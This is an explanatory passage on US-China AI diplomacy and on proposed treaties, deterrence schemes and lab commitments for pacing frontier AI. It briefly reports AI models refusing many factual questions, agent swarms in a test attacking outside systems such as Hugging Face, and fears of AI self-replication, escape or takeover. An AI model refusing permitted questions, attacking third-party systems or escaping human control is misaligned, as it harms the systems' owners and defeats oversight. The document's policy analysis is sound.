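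*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) links the Chinese complaint to American limits on chip exports and on investment in Chinese AI. It also notes that giving the United Nations the leading role could sideline the United States. Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese foreign ministry's account, saw "very limited consensus" and no material result.

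Each government used the meeting partly to complain about something the other would not discuss. Neither government's account includes a date for another meeting, a list of shared risks or a procedure for reporting accidents. But the talks gave officials from both sides their first formal chance to compare views of AI risk.

The two sides still did not agree on nuclear weapons. Twelve days before the meeting, the American official Paul Dean had publicly urged China and Russia to match the three-power promise (Torode, 2024, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*). In June, The Washington Times (2024) reported that China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces during the Geneva talks. The newspaper attributed this to Chhabra but quoted him saying only that all countries should sign up to the American position. China had clearly not agreed to the promise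 by then, but the evidence that it refused outright is thin.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments had more success at the United Nations. In March 2024, the General Assembly unanimously adopted an American resolution on AI for sustainable development. In July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, though an American official told Breaking Defense that the United States had "negotiated very hard" with China over the March text.

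The United States and China agreed more easily in the 193-member UN General Assembly than in talks with each other. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and these two dealt with civilian AI, so each government could support the other's text without changing its weapons, export controls or labs. China also preferred the United Nations as a forum, while American officials described their contacts with China as partly a competition to shape the rules.

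China had another chance to accept the nuclear promise in September 2024, when officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul to discuss military AI. Their non-binding "Blueprint for Action" called for human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not sign, Fortune (2024) reported. In APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, the nuclear expert Tong Zhao explained that China took part in such discussions but was very cautious about specific commitments that might later limit its options.

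### The Lima statement

Biden met Xi for the last time as president on November 16, 2024, in Lima, Peru, eleven days after Donald Trump won the American election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons."

The two governments negotiated the wording beforehand, and each published it in its own readout. The presidents did not sign or issue a joint document. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces both readouts. The first Chinese readout contains the sentence on nuclear weapons in almost the same words as the American one, but leaves out two other points. A fuller account from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima*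 (2024), added them the next day.

| Point | American readout | First Chinese readout | Chinese account of November 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International cooperation and AI "for good" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dealing with AI risks and making AI safer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Care in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |

The small differences that remain in English barely affect the meaning. In the American text, the leaders agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", and in the later Chinese text, they agreed to adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" when developing it. Neither version contains a test for what is prudent.

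More importantly, none of the three texts mentions AI in the sentence on nuclear weapons. The sentence appears among others about AI, and Sullivan presented it to reporters as a statement about AI and nuclear policy, so its purpose is fairly clear. Still, the Carnegie Endowment goes beyond the wording when it describes a promise never to let AI seize control of launch decisions, because the leaders only affirmed a "need".

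### What the promise covers and omits

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The three-power promise of 2022 also covers the steps that inform and carry out that decision. If a computer wrongly reports an incoming attack and a president orders a launch in response, a human has still made the decision. The Lima wording would also permit a system that recommends targets and gives the president a few minutes to approve them.

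The statement does not specify which human must be in control. A leader could authorize military commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact with the capital. It is less clear whether a leader could switch on a machine that fires under set conditions, since the human decision would come long before the launch. The Soviet Union built such a system during the Cold War, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", which can launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead or unable to act. The Washington Times says it is reportedly still in use.

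Russia took no part in the Lima statement and had not made the promise that Dean asked of it. After China's statement, Russia was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had not accepted some form of human control, and it had the best-known automatic system. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons outside the treaty, also took no part in the statement. Because nuclear restraint is a weakest-link good among the armed states, an understanding between two of them reduces the danger only in their dealings with each other.

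Conventional weapons fall only under the vague sentence on military AI. The two countries could still let AI choose targets for drones or missiles, and a mistake in a conventional battle could escalate to nuclear war. AI could also make nuclear war more likely without playing any part in a launch. The Washington Times cites testimony to a congressional commission that AI may help track mobile missiles and submarines by processing large amounts of sensor data. A country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has a reason to prepare to fire sooner, which leaves people less time to judge a warning.

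The statement has no provision for verification. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show whether a person or a program controls it. Inspecting the software would expose some of the most secret systems either country has, and an inspector could not rule out a later change. Lawfare cites this problem and low trust as reasons to expect slow progress. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban avoided inspections by prohibiting only tests they could detect from afar, but nobody can detect a broken promise of human control that way.

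### The dispute over no first use

American officials wanted China to promise that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, while Chinese officials wanted the United States to promise not to use them first. *China and the International Debate on No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Zhao, 2021) describes China as the only nuclear-armed country with an unconditional policy of no first use. In February 2024, China proposed that the largest nuclear powers negotiate a treaty on no first use.

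American administrations of both parties have rejected such a policy. Marshall Billingslea, Trump's former envoy for arms control, told The Washington Times (2024) that it would increase the risk of war by encouraging attacks with non-nuclear weapons. He wanted to keep opponents unsure of what might bring a nuclear response. Mount's *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks* (2024) defended the idea. American officials said they would not "shy away" from discussing China's proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Arms Policy Stays Course Despite Buildup*, but they did not accept it.

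Each country was therefore asking the other to adopt a policy that it already had itself, and so gave up nothing by asking. Human control is meant to prevent a launch that no leader chose, while no first use is meant to keep leaders from choosing to launch too readily. A promise of no first use could even weaken human control. A country that will fire only after an attack must be sure that it can still respond once its leaders or communications are gone, which may tempt it to automate part of the response.

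China accepted the sentence on human control at Lima without getting a treaty on no first use. Why it changed its mind is unknown, and when asked, Sullivan told reporters to ask the Chinese. Zhao's explanation of China's caution in September may also help explain its consent in November, because the Lima sentence constrains China less than the Seoul text would have. The Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* adds that human control already had considerable support in Chinese policy circles, and that China was more willing to endorse broad principles than limits on its forces.

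### Was the promise cheap?

There is a good case that the statement changed nothing. Leaders who spend their careers gaining power have little wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. Before Woodside, Breaking Defense quoted the view that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said he did not think there was an imminent risk of anyone handing over that control. In Barrett's terms, the agreement was self-enforcing because neither side wanted to break it. But such an agreement adds little protection beyond what the parties would have provided on their own.

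Sullivan answered that "you need to start somewhere". He saw a longer-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing in either field. The two countries had never made this statement before, and he hoped it would be a foundation for further work. Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called the statement a big victory for Biden. The Lowy Institute considered it the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

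The history of the negotiations partly supports Sullivan's view. China did not make the promise at Woodside, in Geneva or in Seoul, so it apparently saw some disadvantage in doing so, even if it had no plan to automate its launches. Later negotiators can also build on the shared wording. They can ask whether "decision" includes the warning a leader receives, and cite the sentence if either country seems to be moving away from it.

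The statement's value as a precedent depends on whether governments use it. The next step would have been for military officers from both sides to discuss which systems the principle covered. The two governments did not arrange that discussion in Lima, and they did not reach a further understanding on military AI until 2026. The statement suggests that rivals can agree on a principle they both already follow, but it is weaker evidence that they can agree to give up something they want.

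### Why Geneva had no second round

The two governments held no second round of the Geneva talks, and relations worsened during the rest of 2024. The Carnegie Endowment reports that China suspended talks on nuclear arms in July to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States introduced new restrictions on investment, quantum computing and AI. Nicholas Burns, then the American ambassador in Beijing, said that China turned access "on and off as punishment or reward".

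Bad relations only partly explain why the AI talks lapsed, because other meetings continued. Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024 and met Xi, and senior military commanders spoke by video in September. The AI talks were probably easier to drop because neither side expected much from them. American officials refused to discuss the chip controls that China most wanted to change, and China preferred to discuss AI rules at the United Nations. In June, Chhabra had described the talks as a channel to keep open for when it might become "useful and needed". The talks had no fixed schedule, so either government could let them lapse without formally ending them.

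The American election then removed one of the two leaders who had started the talks. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned in May that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance Trump would carry out the agreement on AI, he answered, "No, obviously not." The Lima sentence was a political statement, so it did not legally bind Trump.

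### Separate paths in 2025

Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI the same day. Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. It succeeded the 2023 safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China had both signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Paris, China signed a declaration on open and inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain did not. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

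In April, a trade war pushed American and Chinese tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent. Talks between the two governments that spring and summer focused on tariffs, chips and the rare minerals that China exports.

In July 2025, the two governments published competing plans for AI within days of each other. The American plan treated AI as a race to win and called for resisting Chinese influence in international bodies. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for governing AI with "broad consensus as soon as possible", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). China also proposed a new global organization for AI cooperation.

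China's proposals, like its position in Geneva, pointed toward a universal arrangement. They could give developing countries more say and more access to AI. But an organization the United States would not join could not limit the most capable American models, and China did not offer in its proposals to stop or slow its own frontier development. A government can support a worldwide framework partly because it will take years to negotiate and require little in the meantime.

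With no official talks under way, scientists and former officials kept up some contact. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) notes that Chinese experts had joined foreign colleagues in calling for safety research and policies to reduce AI risks. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, brought together leading Chinese and Western computer scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025 and asked governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

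These experts could discuss loss of control in more detail than the diplomats had in Geneva, because they were not defending export controls or speaking for a government. For the same reason, they could not commit a lab or an army to anything. They could pass proposals to officials, but those proposals could become an agreement only if the two presidents took up AI again.

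## Designs for an agreement between rivals or among allies, 2023 to 2026

The scientists who met in Beijing and Shanghai listed things that no AI system should do. An agreement between governments also needs members, a way to check that they comply, and a response to cheating. Researchers and executives have proposed four main designs, which differ most in the role they give China.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

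In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would stop everyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a run performs, and sets four rules:

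- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of a model that is older than the treaty.

The upper limit is low. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Many of those are open-weight models that no treaty could recall, so the last rule is meant to keep anyone from greatly improving them. Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

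A limit on computation weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips the draft uses as its yardstick, would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. After four years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days. The draft therefore also bans research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial.

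The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that runs the treaty. Both would have to consent to its decisions, so either could block an inspection of its data centers or a ruling that it had cheated. As a last resort, treaty members could take "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centers, and the others would promise not to retaliate. A nuclear-armed state would be unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on its territory, so the threat is more credible against smaller states. If the United States or China resumed training, the main penalty would be that the other resumed too.

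Scher and colleagues do not expect a deal between two countries to last by itself. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Under their plan, members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips and chip-making equipment to outsiders, and could add sanctions. Countries that joined could own and use AI chips under supervision.

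The draft includes a hypothetical route to wide membership. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. They would then notify each other of very large training runs and exchange confidential lists of their data centers. Next, they would test verification methods before accepting limits. Other countries could join along the way by filing the same kinds of reports.

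*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes a similar treaty, but with every country that can make advanced chips included from the start. The chips would report their use to an international agency, which could lower the limit on computation as methods improved.

### Restraint by mutual threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of restraint that needs no signed agreement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state would expect this and therefore hold back.

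In his summary of the paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), Hendrycks argues that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change governments' pursuit of military dominance through AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja expect that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. According to both works, states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and Hendrycks and Khoja want stabilizing measures to make these threats safer.

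The design's clear strength is that neither government has to trust the other's word. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that successful deterrence would slow both sides, but questions whether it would be stable. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which could start a war.

Labs need better security to keep criminals and foreign spies from stealing their models, and most plans for AI safety include it. Each improvement would also make quiet sabotage harder, and the options left to a rival would be more violent.

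Another problem is that a state has to know when a rival is close to superintelligence, and satellites cannot show this. A new training method could also bring the danger closer with little warning. A government might then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Cold War governments made comparable mistakes about far more visible weapons. American officials, for example, feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

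Deterrence can also support a treaty. The MIRI draft keeps sabotage as a last resort, but its limits on computation would give each side a clearer idea of what might provoke an attack.

### A coalition of democracies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a coalition that excludes rivals in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his plan, democracies would secure their chip supply, develop AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to countries that supported them. Eventually, even their adversaries might find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

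This coalition would be easier to form than a pact with China, because its likely members already cooperate on defense and intelligence. Most of the companies that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A coalition with a secure lead could also slow down near a dangerous threshold, because no rival would be close enough to overtake it.

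The usual reply is that the effects of an accident can cross the coalition's borders. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. By excluding China, the coalition loses the chance to agree on precautions with the country most likely to catch up.

The reply is weaker if only the leader's system is dangerous, because the coalition would then control the whole risk. But the coalition would have to use its lead to be cautious, and the lead may be short. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead. If that is right, the coalition could pause for at most about seven months without losing first place.

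China would also have to accept losing the race. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a state with no hope of winning could accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten to use force. A coalition that aims for military superiority makes such threats more likely, and so could create the dangerous standoff that critics of MAIM describe.

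### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield also starts with the United States and its allies but asks more of them. The plan is for four institutions that governments could build separately over years or decades.

The base would be domestic law requiring developers to assess the risks of a very large training run before starting it, protect the model from theft, report on their data centers and let independent testers examine the model before release. These rules would begin at around 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training.

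An international agency would then turn the national rules into common standards and check that countries followed them. Like the IAEA, the nuclear agency it is modeled on, it would also help members share AI's benefits. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency by selling large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met the standards. Each generation of chips becomes outdated within a few years, so a country that broke the rules would soon fall behind even if it kept the chips it had.

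Finally, the allies and their leading companies would train frontier models in a joint project under American leadership. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter program, in which allies shared the costs and received different levels of access, and which became notorious for delays and overspending. The American government would make the main decisions, but involving so many partners would make it harder to plan a secret attack, which might reassure China somewhat.

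Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, and expects the agency would probably exclude China too. The chip agreement could still let China regain access to advanced chips by proving that it met the standards, which the export controls of 2024 did not allow. But China would have to submit to checks by its rivals' agency, under rules it had not helped to write. Belfield would postpone agreements with adversaries until the joint project is well established, but the most dangerous systems may already exist by then.

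### The four designs side by side

| | US–China treaty | Mutual threat | Coalition of democracies | Allied institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The two leaders first, then nearly all states | None formally | Democracies | The United States and its allies |
| Promise | No training above a fixed limit | None | To share chips and AI's benefits | To follow common safety rules |
| Checking | Inspectors, chip tracking and spying | Spying | Mostly through existing alliances | An agency and a chip registry |
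| Penalty | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Sabotage or force | Loss of benefits | Loss of chips |
| Outsiders | Denied chips and pressed to join | Also at risk of sabotage | Denied chips and outcompeted | Can earn chips by complying |

The two designs that exclude China are easier to start because they build on existing alliances and export controls, but they do little about the danger from China's own models except delay those models' development. The treaty covers that danger directly but depends on checks that two governments that distrust each other would both accept.

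### How the parties would check one another

Verification starts with counting chips, which is easier because the supply chain has few producers. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield suggests that a basic registry could begin with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and Amazon. New chips could carry an identity number, and each owner would be responsible for its chips until it recorded their sale. Random audits would check whether the chips were where the registry listed them.

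A registry can also check some chips' locations remotely by sending each chip a coded challenge and timing the reply. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a late reply may mean that the chip is farther away than its owner says.

Older chips are harder to count, because buyers already have them and may have smuggled some. Governments would have to check sales records, power use and company reports. China also makes its own chips, and it would have to open its factories to monitors before anyone could be sure of the total.

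The next step is to find the data centers. According to Scher and colleagues, sites with more than 100,000 H100s or their equivalent are hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Satellites and spies would therefore not be enough to enforce that limit, though they might be enough for a limit a hundred times higher.

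Inspectors must then learn whether the chips are training a new model or only running an old one, which the treaty would allow. Several methods could help:

- The operator declares what it ran, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work to see whether the results match.
- Meters outside the chips record power, heat and network traffic, which can differ between training and ordinary use.
- Slow connections between groups of chips make large training runs impractical, because training usually needs far more communication between chips.
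- Security features inside each chip report its work or stop it from running without permission.

Inspections and camera monitoring could begin with existing technology, but the features inside chips need more development. Scher and colleagues use an earlier estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand a state trying to cheat in secret, though weaker ones might be possible within months. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress, and thought that owners could probably get around remote monitoring. They therefore propose keeping inspectors at the data centers. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off, which is much easier to confirm.

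Checking how people use finished models is even harder. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could not yet do enough AI research to make such checks urgent. That judgment is now out of date, because AI agents do a growing share of the leading labs' research. An agreement that stopped only training would let a lab use its existing models to look for better training methods.

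Inspections of suspected sites would cover what the counting missed. Under the MIRI draft, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's request, and could face up to 20 visits a year. If the suspect were one of the council's two members, the council would need that member's consent, so a refusal could serve as a warning but could not prove anything.

Whistleblowers could reveal projects that leave few physical traces, such as secret research. The draft would protect them from punishment and offer them and their families asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier work, so a secret project would have to recruit from a small community. Some of these people may fear superintelligence themselves. But a government is likely to treat a citizen who reports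 its secret project to a rival as a spy, and the treaty's protections would be hardest to enforce for the whistleblowers who most needed them.

### Why two parties may accept simpler checks than 190

The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras, and has to produce findings that governments with very different interests will accept. In a bilateral agreement, each government only has to satisfy itself that the other is complying. It can rely on secret intelligence without sharing it, and can accept some uncertainty if it expects to notice a serious violation in time to respond.

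The United States and the Soviet Union worked this way in the early 1970s. After years of disagreement over inspectors, they agreed to limit nuclear missiles and to check compliance with satellites, other sensors and spies. Each side could check without the other's active help, although each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Their agreements included inspectors only later.

Two governments can also give each other's inspectors access to their data centers. An American inspector in a Chinese data center and a Chinese inspector in an American one would see similar secrets, so each side would have a reason to protect what it learned. A universal agency would have to promise 190 governments the same protection, and a leak from any of its staff could help many countries at once. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on a model for inspections.

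Simpler checks would cover less, however. An AI agreement modeled on the missile limits would apply mainly to very large data centers. It would also leave out chips in other countries unless the two governments monitored those too, which would bring back many of the difficulties of a wider treaty.

### How such an agreement would end

Governments would be reluctant to give up the benefits of better AI forever, so an agreement to limit it needs terms for loosening the limits. It also has to deal with a member that wants to leave early. In 2026, Finke looked for precedents in eight cases, including the Washington Naval Treaty and major agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change. None defined the conditions for considering its purpose complete. They mostly set out how an unhappy member could leave.

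Formal exit terms are only a partial guide to how long states keep their promises. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 was to last 15 years, with possible five-year extensions. Either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. Its successor, New START, cut the notice to three months, but Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired, accusing the United States of breaking it. No member has formally left the Biological Weapons Convention, yet Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had violated it.

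A pact between two leading states could lose one of them because of a threat from outside. The closest precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a bilateral agreement that limited defenses against nuclear missiles. The United States left it in 2002, and President George W. Bush explained that it hindered protection against missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states.

Finke compares several conditions for relaxing limits on AI. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it would lift the limits whether or not AI had become safe, and labs could spend the waiting period preparing to race. Several years without serious accidents might show only that the limits were working, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, though governments might not accept its judgment.

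Technical tests have similar problems. In one case that Finke describes, paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Because no condition for lifting the limits is good enough yet, Finke proposes a fixed term of five years. The members would set up an organization at the start to work out when development could safely continue. If they could not agree on its proposals by the end of the term, they could extend the limits for two years or let them lapse. This lets members sign before settling the hardest question, but it favors whoever wants to resume, because a member could reject every proposal and then refuse the extension.

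A member could leave early with four months' notice, a period Finke bases on the fastest data center construction. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that was far behind, obtains enough chips to match the members and begins building data centers. If the notice period were longer, the outsider could overtake the members while they waited to leave. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in an earlier study of 86 international agreements. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

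The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice because Scher and colleagues want to protect everyone else from a member that leaves, whereas Finke wants to protect the departing member. During those 12 months, the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. A great power that had decided to race would be unlikely to do so voluntarily. Scher and colleagues mention ways to make departure harder, such as switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's chips. Each government would have to install these switches before the dispute began, giving its main rival a way to disable much of its economy.

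### Would any major power agree?

In 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no major AI power had a reason to offer terms the others could accept. The United States could regulate its own labs without foreign help and showed little interest in making concessions, even to its allies. A Chinese proposal would fail without equally strong American support, which Leicht did not expect. Both governments had also begun to guard their best models as strategic assets, so they had more to lose by letting foreigners check them.

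Leicht adds that governments disagree about how much AI matters. A country that thinks it is negotiating about consumer protection will reopen the deal when it realizes the subject is military power. The European Union's AI Act nearly failed this way. It began as technical regulation and became an argument about economic policy once AI was in the news.

The claim about the United States is the easiest to answer, because American law can restrain American labs but not a data center in China. If an accident there could harm Americans, the United States needs China's cooperation to prevent it, and China needs the same from the United States. Leicht's argument is therefore strongest for harms that stay within one country, such as unfair business practices, and weakest for a catastrophe that crosses borders.

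Incentives also depend on what leaders believe. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government feared superintelligence enough to stop, but they expect that to change if leaders come to understand the danger. The race models partly support this expectation, since rivals in them prefer joint restraint once they think the risk is high enough. But the models do not show how leaders would come to think so, and Leicht doubts that a sudden "wake-up call" will convince them.

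Leicht's objection to the cost of verification is harder to answer. The best available response is to begin with promises that reveal little, such as advance notice of very large training runs. Such agreements would build some trust and test the verification methods, but they would not stop a dangerous run.

Leicht still expects narrow agreements after a crisis, such as a major cyberattack or the spread of a dangerous system to a hostile group. The Washington Naval Treaty came only after Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear program dealt with one danger from one country and won support from the United States, China and Russia, although it did not last.

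Waiting for a crisis is risky if the crisis is a loss of control, because a superintelligent system that escapes may leave leaders no time to negotiate. A failed cyberattack, by contrast, may scare them into acting. Scher and colleagues point out that chips keep spreading while governments wait, and that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

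Leicht wants experts to prepare short proposals, each of which leaders could adopt without the others at an emergency summit. Parts of the longer designs would suit that purpose. Two presidents could agree overnight to notify each other of large training runs or to register new chips, but a ban on AI research would take much longer to define and check.

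## Agreements among the leading labs, 2023 to December 2026

A few executives can make a joint promise quickly, without a treaty or a legislative vote. The leading labs have made several since 2023. Most concern testing and disclosure, and none sets a common limit on how fast the labs may improve their models.

### Promises from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft, and publish what their systems could and could not do. Nine more companies made similar promises over the next year.

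In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on public evidence that they were keeping their commitments. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average for protecting model parameters was only 17 percent, but some companies may have had good security and published nothing about it. A low score therefore does not prove that a company broke its commitments.

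Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum that month to develop safety methods and share information. It has done both, but it cannot stop a member from releasing a model. One of its technical reports describes one way to measure whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack. Novices simulate the main steps with and without the model, and the testers compare how often the novices succeed in each case.

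At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The main American labs published frameworks, though Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by the deadline. Several other companies missed the deadline.

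The Seoul promise is the closest the labs came in those years to agreeing to stop. But each company sets its own limits, judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, and can change them. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Neither company had promised to keep running such tests, and neither committed to a regular schedule. The tests covered only publicly available models, so neither lab learned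 what the other was developing in private.

### The employees' letter

By the summer of 2026, AI was doing much of the work on the next models, and some of the people in charge of that work wanted a way to slow it down. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on an open letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. The number of signatories later passed 1,200, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Plus de 1200 salariés de l'IA appellent à ralentir la course*.

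The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

They asked for the option to slow down but did not promise to use it. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that no developer was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller lab, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

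### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

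Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. It does not mean halting training. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their failures. He now believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

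- **Embedded evaluators:** Each frontier lab gives a team from an outside organization, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The team checks whether the lab follows its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the lab trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination:** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law requires it.
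- **Global coordination:** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Only the promise on evaluators binds Anthropic. Amodei made it without waiting for other labs and asked governments to require the same of them. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. They had started work by November.

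This promise is useful because it would make a later promise to slow down easier to check, though it does not itself oblige Anthropic to slow down. It resembles Fudenberg and Koh's proposal to put an outside evaluator in each lab so that rivals learn sooner when one of them speeds up.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators at a lab have no such power, though they can embarrass the company by publishing an unfavorable report. That may be enough to make it fix a faulty test but is unlikely to make it give up its lead.

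Amodei ranks possible global agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest.

### How much time the labs could buy alone

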